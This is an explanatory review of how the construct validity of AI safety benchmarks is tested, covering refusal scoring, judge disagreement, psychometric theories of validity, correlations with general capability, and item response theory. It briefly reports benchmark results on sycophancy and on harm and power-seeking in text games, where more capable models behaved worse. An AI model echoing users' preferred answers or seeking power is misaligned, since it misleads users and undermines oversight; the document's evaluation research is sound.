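# Interventional and cross-model evidence for the construct validity of safety benchmarks

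## What construct validity means and the two ways to test it

A safety benchmark is a standardised test of whether an AI model behaves in ways that could cause harm. Some benchmarks measure how often a language model complies with dangerous requests, while others measure how often it repeats common falsehoods or favours one social group over another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that developers cite the scores in the documents they publish with new models, auditors use them to advise on deployment, and the European Union's AI Act requires standardised evaluations of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. These uses rely on scores reflecting the property the benchmark is named for. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which they do. Researchers can test it by comparing scores across many models,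 or by deliberately changing one model and measuring how its score changes.

A benchmark consists of a set of items, a scoring rule, and a claim about a property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same division, with a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". For example, the items in a refusal benchmark might be 200 harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or with making a weapon. The scoring rule might be a second language model, the judge, which marks each response as a refusal or not. A model that refuses 180 of the 200 requests scores 90%, and its developer then claims that the model tends to refuse harmful requests.

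### From the score to the claim

The statement that a model "refused 90% of these prompts" is a tally, while the statement that it "tends to refuse harmful requests" describes a disposition, which also covers requests nobody has written yet. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) calls the tally the data and the disposition the claim. A warrant connects the two, in this case the assumption that a single tendency to refuse lies behind all the responses. Developers sometimes keep to the narrower statement. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 98.76% of the time, against 97.27% for its predecessor, and concluded that it "more reliably refuses these violative requests". The word "these" limits the conclusion to the requests tested, and a conclusion about violative requests in general would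 need a good deal more support.

Part of the difficulty is that the 200 requests are whatever the benchmark's makers thought of or had to hand, not a random sample of all harmful requests, so the true rate could lie outside the range of about 86% to 94% that sampling error alone would give. Some requests may also test something other than refusal. About a quarter of the items that Stewart and colleagues analysed from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. They argue that whether a model does so depends mostly on what it memorised in training and much less on whether it judges the request harmful. A model could pass those items because it can't recall the text, even if it would not have refused.

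The scoring rule can matter even more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran 13 open models on prompts from five safety benchmarks and scored the responses with every benchmark's scorer. They generated each response once and reused it, so any difference between scorers came from the scoring. On one prompt set, ForbiddenQuestions, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the responses unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful detail, rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The other three scorers rated roughly 29%, 35% and 45% unsafe. The pass rate for these responses therefore ranged from 3% to 88%, depending on the scorer.

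Even a judge that looks only for refusals needs a rule for what counts as one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) prints a judge's instructions with five grades, from a direct answer to a complete shutdown of the conversation. The second grade covers hedged or partial answers and responses that decline the exact request but offer a safe alternative. Counting these as refusals could easily change the refusal benchmark's score by several points.

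It may also be unclear whether the model itself refused. Commercial models often run behind a separate classifier that blocks some requests before the model has answered. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was given 97 harmful prompts, the classifier blocked 18.6% of them and the model wrote a refusal to another 71.1%. The total is almost exactly the 90% in the example, but only the refusals the model wrote reflect its own inclination. On a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent refusals.

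The items and the rule also don't determine what a high score means. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test called RefusalBench, which has 166 prompts of the kinds that leading models usually decline and a judge model that identifies refusals. It has the same parts as the refusal benchmark above, but its developers treated most refusals as a fault, so a higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where they reversed the scoring.

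A claim about safety can also cover more conditions than the benchmark tested. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. Whether a benchmark showed a decline in safety would therefore have depended on whether it tested only single messages or only longer conversations.

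### Constructs, reliability and validity

A construct is a property that a benchmark is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. In the example, it is the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which evaluators infer from individual refusals, much as a teacher infers mathematical ability from exam answers. Construct validity is the degree to which the 90% reflects that tendency rather than the judge's strictness, the model's memory for song lyrics or a classifier placed in front of the model.

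Reliability is a more modest property than validity. It is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. An overall score is probably more reliable than these labels for single prompts, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Labels for requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, which fits the suspicion that those items measure something else.

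Judges can also disagree with each other. Larsen's two judges gave the same label 89% of the time on the two models they both labelled. Human raters also disagree about which requests or responses are harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, one of whom had found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm in their own field. Some of the developers saw such disagreement as an obstacle to overcome, while others thought it was inherent to the subject because people hold different views of what is safe. If the second group is right, more training for raters will not remove the disagreement, and the benchmark's claim needs a definition of "harmful" before anyone can test it.

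One of the interviewees called reliability a "necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". The ForbiddenQuestions scorer shows why reliability is not sufficient. It rated nearly everything unsafe on every prompt set that Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave it, so its scores were very consistent but reveal almost nothing about how the models differ.

Two further terms describe how a valid score should relate to other scores. Convergent validity means that measures of the same construct agree. If a second refusal benchmark uses different requests and a different judge, the two should still rank models in much the same order. Discriminant validity means that a measure can be separated from measures of different constructs. Scores on the refusal benchmark should not simply reproduce scores on a test of general knowledge, because the benchmark might then be measuring overall ability. Over-refusal,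 the refusal of harmless requests, is more closely related to what the benchmark measures and harder to separate from it. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the refusal benchmark but be useless, so developers need a separate measure to distinguish good judgement from blanket caution.

### How often developers check

Two reviews suggest that many benchmarks are released with little evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 articles, most of them recent, that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even under a lenient standard that could count an argument that the benchmark's design captured what users want. In 35.2% of the articles, the results were compared with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena, and a convergent test starts from such comparisons.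 The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, where practice could be better or worse.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed, as the refusal benchmark does, and that only 38% grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They describe these counts as indicative because the coding was manual. They object that developers report resistance to particular prompts as though it were safety in general.

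They also show how much the difference can matter once a score has to support a claim about use. Their correction multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, a difference of less than 3 percentage points. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 requests involved self-harm and about 14 in 10,000 were hateful. The formula gives roughly 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. These estimates assume that the benchmark's refusal rates carry over to real requests, which is again a question of validity.

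### Two tests of the refusal benchmark

One way to test the benchmark is to score fifty models on it, from different developers and of different sizes. The researcher scores the same fifty on a second refusal benchmark, an over-refusal benchmark and some tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then ranks the models on each. For every pair of benchmarks, a correlation shows how closely the two rankings agree. The usual choice is Spearman's coefficient, which, if no models are tied, is

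ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and exactly reversed orders give −1. If each of the fifty models stood five places higher or lower on one benchmark than on the other, ρ would be 0.94. A valid refusal benchmark should correlate strongly with the second refusal benchmark and less strongly with the tests of knowledge and reasoning.

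Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did a study of this form with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They had no trusted refusal test to use as a standard, since few if any benchmarks have themselves been checked this way. So they grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one names, and tested whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups. For safety concepts, the agreement within groups was often weak. Evidence from how scores vary together across models is called cross-model evidence. It appears to show whether a benchmark ranks existing models as other measures of the same property do, and differently from measures of other properties.

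The other test needs only one model. A researcher makes one copy more inclined to refuse, perhaps by adding a cautious instruction to its system prompt (the text a developer places before every conversation), and another copy less inclined to refuse, perhaps through further training. The researcher then gives the original and both altered versions the same 200 requests, with the same judge. If the original scores 90%, the cautious version should score higher and the permissive one lower, while all three should do about equally well on a test of general knowledge. If all three scored 90% on the benchmark, it would probably not be measuring what its name says, provided that the changes had really altered the model's inclination to refuse.

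Developers already make such comparisons for practical reasons. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harm. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, were more directly concerned with validity. They told models to answer as a person with a given personality, and used a 300-item questionnaire to confirm that the instruction had shifted the models' self-described traits. A disagreeable, careless and anxious persona lowered GPT-4.1's score on a test of everyday moral judgement by 26.4 percentage points, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 3. A difference in general ability could hardly explain so large a gap, although the result does not by itself establish that the moral test measures morality.

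Interventional evidence comes from deliberately changing a model and comparing its scores with those of the unchanged model. It appears to show whether a change in the construct changes the score, which is what some psychologists take validity to mean.

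## How psychologists have argued about causal and correlational validation

Psychologists also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety, and their debate about what makes a test valid, which began in the 1950s, has produced three main accounts. On the nomological account, a test is valid if its scores relate to other measurements and events as a theory of the construct predicts. On the causal account, it is valid if the construct exists and differences in it produce differences in scores. On the inferential account, validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from scores and depends on how well they can support those conclusions. Someone who accepts the causal account will probably want to see an intervention before trusting a benchmark, while correlations may largely satisfy someone who accepts the nomological account. However, the psychologists who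 proposed the nomological account also asked for experiments.

### A construct as a place in a network

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered tests that have no accepted standard to check them against. An employer can compare aptitude test scores with later job performance, but psychologists had no such standard for anxiety or hostility. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called the whole system of laws a nomological network. Some of these laws connect constructs to each other, and others connect constructs to things people can observe. Without laws of the second kind, the network would make no testable predictions.

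In an example invented by Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test called X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X could therefore measure either anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and they are highest on average among patients diagnosed with anxiety. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl would then be fairly confident that X measures proneness to anxiety, provided that the theory of anxiety explains the correlations that were found and does not predict any that were missing.

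They doubted that a single number could express construct validity, but they showed how correlations can set rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, perhaps 0.60² = 36% of the variation is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is less certain than the upper one, because the test and the laboratory problem might share something other than creativity.

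Besides correlations, Cronbach and Meehl listed as evidence whether groups differ as expected, whether a test's items are consistent with one another, how scores change over time, and how people arrive at their answers. For studying change, they considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than a retest after uncontrolled events. In one of their examples, patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on a maze test devised by the psychologist Stanley Porteus, but no worse on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued that the maze was therefore a better measure of planfulness.

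An intervention that changes scores can also count against a test. If people's scores on a personality test change greatly when the instructions change from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer", the test can't be a very good guide to how they typically behave. Whether a large change supports or undermines the test depends on what the theory predicts for that intervention. Studies of how people arrive at their answers can also count against a test. Observing students as they take a mathematics test may show that many of their errors come from misreading the questions, in which case a low score doesn't necessarily indicate poor mathematical ability.

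A failed prediction doesn't show whether the test fails to measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. The same uncertainty arises when a cautious system prompt fails to raise a model's refusal score. People also have to agree on the network before evidence can settle their disagreements about a test. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. A result that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Developers face much the same problem when they disagree about whether a safe alternative counts as a refusal.

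### Separating the construct from the method

Two tests may correlate because their questions take the same form. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can make people's scores differ. They proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. The table below uses invented data for fifty language models. It covers two constructs, refusal of harmful requests and honesty, each measured by multiple-choice questions about what the model would do and by written answers that a judge grades. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each measure with itself on a second run.

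| | Refusal, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Refusal, written | Honesty, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal, multiple choice** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Honesty, multiple choice** | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| **Refusal, written** | 0.46 | 0.18 | (0.85) | |
| **Honesty, written** | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.60 | (0.86) |

The two refusal measures correlate 0.46 and the two honesty measures 0.44, far enough above zero to show some convergent validity. These correlations are also higher than those between measures that share neither construct nor method, which are 0.18 and 0.22. Campbell and Fiske said this requirement might seem too obvious to state, but found that published tests often failed it. The invented benchmarks fail the next requirement, which is that two measures of the same construct should correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs that share a method. The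 measures that share only a method correlate 0.70 and 0.60. Campbell and Fiske also required the traits to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used, which can only be tested with at least three traits.

Subtracting the average correlations gives a rough idea of how much the method matters. Measures that share neither a construct nor a method correlate 0.20 on average. Sharing a construct raises the average by 0.25, to 0.45, while sharing a method raises it by 0.45, to 0.65. A researcher who had only the multiple-choice scores would see a correlation of 0.70 between refusal and honesty and might conclude that they are nearly the same thing in language models, even though most of that correlation is a method effect.

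The real tables that Campbell and Fiske collected were often worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Another table covered mechanical and electrical knowledge, each tested in verbal and pictorial form. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variation came from something common to all four tests, about 21% from the verbal or pictorial form, and only about 12% from the subject matter. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that nobody could interpret the 61%, which might reflect general technical competence but might equally reflect the multiple-choice format and answer sheets that all the tests shared.

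The matrix therefore depends on the methods being different. Campbell and Fiske described independence as a matter of degree, on a continuum from reliability (agreement between very similar methods) to validity (agreement between very different ones). Two refusal benchmarks with different requests but the same judge model would fall somewhere in the middle. What counts as method also depends on the researcher's purpose. Blanket caution distorts a test of whether a model recognises harmful requests, but it is what a test of over-refusal is meant to measure.

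### Correlators and experimenters

Campbell and Fiske's matrix deals only with how scores vary among test-takers. Cronbach (1957) had already complained in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* that psychologists who study such variation hardly talked to those who run experiments. Correlational psychologists looked for patterns in the differences that already exist between people, while experimenters were interested only in the differences they created and treated variation between individuals as error. In a survey that asked American psychologists to rate historical figures in their field, esteem for the experimenters correlated −0.80 with esteem for those who used correlational methods.

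Cronbach thought that construct validation needed both correlational and experimental methods. A theory of anxiety predicts that some groups will be more anxious than others, and correlational methods can test that. It also predicts that certain experiences will make a person more anxious, and "only an experimental approach can test those predictions". He called experiment a "proper and necessary means of validating tests" and expected future researchers to examine how test scores respond to practice, drugs and altered instructions. In one of his examples, one psychologist uses a personality test to pick out people who become highly involved in a task, and another creates the same involvement experimentally in one of two matched groups. If the two studies give the same results, both procedures can be said to embody the same construct.

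He also gave an example in which an experimenter who compared only averages would have missed the main result. Children in Vienna either watched a film or read the text of its soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same in the two groups, but the medium changed what comprehension depended on. Scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text.

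In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson named two things that a validation study can establish: construct representation, which concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that produce the answers, and nomothetic span, which concerns what the score correlates with. Researchers investigate construct representation by varying the tasks to see which features make them harder or change the response. They investigate nomothetic span by comparing many test-takers, who need to differ from each other.

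A test can have a broad nomothetic span while its construct representation is wrong. Suppose every model in a sample refuses harmful requests by reacting to alarming words such as "bomb". Their scores on two refusal benchmarks could still correlate strongly, because some models would react to such words more readily than others. To discover the process, a researcher would have to remove the alarming words from harmful requests while keeping the harm, and add such words to harmless ones. Embretson's distinction explains how many favourable correlations can leave the source of the answers unknown, but it doesn't quite match the distinction between experiments and correlations, since an experiment can change the test-taker as well as the task.

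### Existence and causation

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) removed correlation from the definition of validity. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. If no general tendency to refuse harmful requests existed, no benchmark could measure it, however well the scores correlated with other things.

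They argued, against the older view, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Height and weight correlate strongly among adults, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. A correlation also depends on who is in the sample. A tape measure's readings will correlate only weakly with almost anything among adults of about the same height, although the tape measure works just as well. A network of correlations may also not single out one attribute, because different attributes can have very similar relations to everything else. A test could then fit the network for honesty while measuring, for example, a wish to please.

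In their view, validation research should therefore examine the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, not the attribute's relations with other attributes. This is close to what Embretson called construct representation. A test can be valid even if nobody has intervened on the attribute. Nobody can change the temperature of a distant star, but it still affects the light that astronomers measure. An intervention is evidence that the causal relation holds, and in many cases there may be no better evidence. The causal claim also does not have to describe change within each person, because the relevant variation may be between people.

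The causal account also makes validity all-or-nothing. An unreliable test is still valid if the attribute has some causal effect on its scores, and how well the test measures the attribute is a separate question. Most psychologists, like most people who write about benchmarks, treat validity as a matter of degree and include many questions about how well a test measures. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) objects to this habit and describes "construct validity" as a catch-all for difficult measurement problems.

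The main alternative treats the breadth of the concept as a strength. The educational psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. Michael Kane later developed this into a method in which the tester writes down each step from the score to its use, then looks for evidence for the weakest steps. For a refusal benchmark, the steps might run from the judge's labels to the model's performance on similar requests, then to its behaviour with real users, and finally to the decision to release it. On this view, a benchmark could have a causal link between the attribute and the score and still be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

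Kane also answered the demand that the attribute exist by distinguishing observable attributes, such as a tendency to perform in a certain way on a range of tasks, from theoretical constructs that are supposed to explain the performance. The claim that a model tends to refuse harmful requests can be about an observable attribute. To support it, a developer needs a good sample of requests and conditions, but doesn't need to show that a single thing inside the model produces all the refusals. The claim that the model refuses because it has an aversion to harm involves a theoretical construct and needs much more evidence. Borsboom and colleagues would reply that this confuses whether a test is valid with whether anyone is justified in believing so. That distinction seems right, but an evaluator deciding whether to use a benchmark can rely only on the evidence.

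### Which account suits language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compared the three accounts for tests of capabilities such as reasoning and argued for the nomological one. His main objection to the causal account is that it commits researchers to the existence of reasoning inside a language model. Such a commitment is at least plausible for people, because reasoning presumably has some basis in the brain, but he finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute and not merely behave in ways that resemble human reasoning.

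Freiesleben considered three replies that a defender of the causal account could make. The first is to cite interpretability research, which looks for the internal parts of a model that produce particular behaviour. He thinks the results are too fragmentary, because they mostly concern narrow matters such as the location of Paris or the addition of numbers. The second is to conclude that nobody can measure capabilities in language models. He calls this overly restrictive, since talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. The third is to define a capability as a pattern of behaviour. But one piece of behaviour does not usually cause another, so the causal account would be reduced to a set of associations, which is roughly what the nomological account offers.

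Freiesleben thinks the inferential account gives researchers little help in working out what a complex construct is, and notes that Kane thought claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network behind them. He proposes that researchers draw up the network first, build benchmarks for the narrow tasks that make up a capability, and then check whether scores across a leaderboard correlate as the network predicts. If they don't, he would usually suspect the benchmarks before the theory. He also thinks the approach should be easier to apply to models than to people, because a researcher can give one model any number of tests.

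One can turn this last point against Freiesleben, because models are also far easier to manipulate than people. When a researcher changes a copy of a model, the original is an almost perfect control, and neither version has had any practice on the test. The researcher can also undo the change, repeat it at different strengths, or alter the model's internal activity in the middle of an answer. Psychologists who want to know whether differences in honesty cause differences in scores on an honesty test mostly have to study people as they are. If his objection is that evidence for causes inside the model is lacking, interventions are a way to obtain it, perhaps sooner for a fairly narrow disposition, such as refusing harmful requests, than for reasoning.

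The reply is weaker against his doubts about what a construct means. If a change to a model's internal activity reliably raises its refusal score, something the researcher altered must affect the score, but it could be an inclination to refuse harmful requests, a general reluctance to answer, or a sensitivity to alarming words. To tell these apart, the researcher has to check what else the change affects, such as whether the model now refuses harmless requests too. This again requires a network of expected relations, now between interventions and scores. A researcher who can manipulate models freely has less reason to settle for correlations, but still needs a theory of the construct to interpret the results.

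Freiesleben's procedure is also narrower than Cronbach and Meehl's account, on which he bases it. He translates the network into statistical constraints on benchmark scores, whereas they would have asked for experiments and studies of process too. He does argue that causal structures, if they exist, will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. This holds only if the models in the sample differ enough in the construct and nothing else hides its effect. For example, two valid refusal benchmarks would show almost no correlation across fifty models that were all equally inclined to refuse.

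Another difficulty is where the network comes from. Freiesleben suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities, partly so that words such as "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning, but accepts that the theory may need revision for language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are much more doubtful about borrowing from human testing. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

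Their argument rests on measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. They start from a standard model of how a trait produces the answer to one item:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on the item, ξ is the level of the trait, λ is the loading (how strongly the score depends on the trait), α is the item's baseline, and ε is noise. If α or λ differs between people and language models, the same score need not indicate the same level of the trait. Similar average scores are poor evidence that α and λ match. On a personality questionnaire in which half the items are worded in reverse, a model that gives the same answer to every question will score near the middle of the scale, as many people do. The same problem affects interventions that are checked with human questionnaires. Fitz and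 colleagues found that a persona shifted a model's self-described traits, which shows that its answers changed, but not necessarily that the answers mean what they would mean in a person.

### Coaching and intelligence tests

The same equation applies to one test-taker before and after an intervention. If the loading stays the same and noise averages out, then

change in score = change in α + λ × change in ξ

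A score can therefore rise because the trait has risen or because the item has become easier for someone with the same level of the trait. Psychologists have long known that the two are hard to separate on intelligence tests. People usually do somewhat better the second time they take one, and people who have been coached often do better still, though few psychologists believe that an hour of practice makes people much more intelligent.

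Cronbach and Meehl took a rule for such cases from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual functioning in school as well as the test score, the test's response to coaching supports its validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If only the score improves, the test has poor validity for that purpose. Because the score rises in both cases, judging validity requires a separate measurement, here of schoolwork. The general requirements on interventions mostly concern what that separate measurement has to be.

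Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests*, examined whether practice raises general intelligence by comparing gains across different parts of intelligence tests. Psychologists use *g* for the general factor common to people's scores on all the parts, and some parts have a higher loading on it than others. If practice raised *g*, the parts with the highest loadings should gain most. A rise of 5 points in *g* would add 4 points to a part with a loading of 0.8, but only 2 points to one with a loading of 0.4. The researchers pooled 64 studies in which almost 27,000 people had taken a test more than once. After corrections for statistical artefacts, the correlation between loadings and gains was −1.00, meaning that the parts that best reflected *g* gained least.

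This is good evidence that the gains did not come mainly from higher general intelligence, but it doesn't prove that intelligence stayed the same. In the equation, larger drops in difficulty on the parts with low loadings could hide a small rise in *g*. Although retesting is an intervention, the method is also partly correlational, because the researchers used loadings derived from differences between people to interpret changes within people.

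Psychologists would disagree about the tests themselves. By Gulliksen's rule, gains from coaching that do not carry over to schoolwork count against an intelligence test. Borsboom and colleagues could accept that coaching affects the scores and still call the test valid, provided that differences in intelligence also affect them. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since either side would hesitate to compare a coached person with an uncoached one. The same problem arises when a model is trained on the 200 requests in a refusal benchmark. Its score might rise from 90% to 100%, but a researcher would have to try requests as different as possible from those 200 to learn whether the model had become more inclined to refuse harmful requests.

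## What correlations across models show about safety benchmarks

Language models that do well on one test of knowledge or reasoning tend to do well on others. A safety benchmark might therefore rank models mostly by this general capability rather than by the safety property it is meant to measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, was the first broad check of this possibility. Later studies have examined whether safety benchmarks agree with each other and whether the items in a single benchmark measure the same thing.

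### The capabilities score

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. They put the results in a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. From the standardised matrix they extracted the first principal component, which is the set of weights, one per test, that makes the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). A model's weighted total is its capabilities score:

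capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ

With only two positively correlated tests, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first test and half a standard deviation above average on the second would score about 1.1. In the real data, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, mostly because the tests correlate strongly with each other. If twelve tests all correlated with each other at r, the first component would account for (1 + 11r)/12 of the variation. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between capability tests, which gives 70%. The score is a good summary of what the tests have in common, but it is not separate evidence that models have a single general ability.

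Finally, Ren and colleagues oriented each safety benchmark so that higher scores meant safer behaviour, and computed Spearman's correlation coefficient between the benchmark and the capabilities score. They report the correlation as a percentage and treat anything under 40% as low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

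| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about social groups, with the answer in the text | 76.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | The same questions, with the answer left out | −37.3% |
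| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

TruthfulQA and ETHICS tracked general capability about as closely as one college entrance exam tracks the other. A developer could raise either score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the safety benchmarks they examined. They counted MACHIAVELLI among the benchmarks with low correlations, although −49.9% is a fairly strong relation in the other direction, in which more capable models behaved worse. (The same was true, more strongly, of tests of hazardous knowledge.)

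They suggested that benchmarks of moral knowledge may measure capability while benchmarks of propensities (what a model tends to do) may not, but advised computing the correlation before relying on this distinction. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents resort to harmful tools, is consistent with the distinction. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a popular ranking of general quality.

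Ren and colleagues also warned that "a low correlation does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark". A benchmark that scored models by coin tosses, for example, would have a capabilities correlation near zero. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on R-Judge, in which a model judges whether the recorded actions of an AI agent were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, correlated 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model calls safe, correlated only 0.16. But a model that called every record safe, however dangerous, would get a perfect specificity score, so the lower correlation does not make specificity the better safety measure. Both correlations come from the same answers, so a benchmark's capabilities correlation also depends on how the answers are scored.

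### Item response theory

A capabilities correlation uses only total scores. Two models that each refuse 180 of 200 harmful requests may have refused different ones, and item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes use of that. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose trait level equals the difficulty passes half the time. In a refusal benchmark, a difficult item is a harmful request that few models refuse. Discrimination plays much the same part as the loading λ in the equation for measurement invariance. When a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below it passes 12% of the time. When a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and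 38%, so one answer reveals little about which model is more inclined to refuse.

Software estimates the trait levels, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which items. The one-parameter version gives every item the same discrimination, the three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing, and multidimensional versions give each model more than one trait level.

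The estimates can be unreliable because benchmark studies have only a few dozen or a few hundred models, while human tests often have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by fitting the two-parameter version separately to two halves of their models. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second. They kept 68% when the researchers added prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

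### Saturated refusal datasets

In the two-parameter version of item response theory, an item's information about a model's trait level is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. When a is 1, this is 0.25 for a model with an even chance of passing, but only about 0.05 for a model with a 95% chance. An item that nearly every model passes therefore adds little to a comparison, and many refusal datasets now consist mostly of such items.

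*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores cannot be reliably told apart and are close to the highest attainable score. Stewart and colleagues examined the four datasets in HELM Safety, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford University, that could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. Three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, and only HarmBench, at 67%, still separated the models well enough for further analysis. On a dataset of 200 items, a score of 93% has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so a model that scores 92% could easily outscore one that scores 94% on a different sample of requests.

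Saturation also affects benchmarks outside safety. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly or very highly saturated. But *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies substantial ceiling effects as one way safety benchmarks differ from capability benchmarks.

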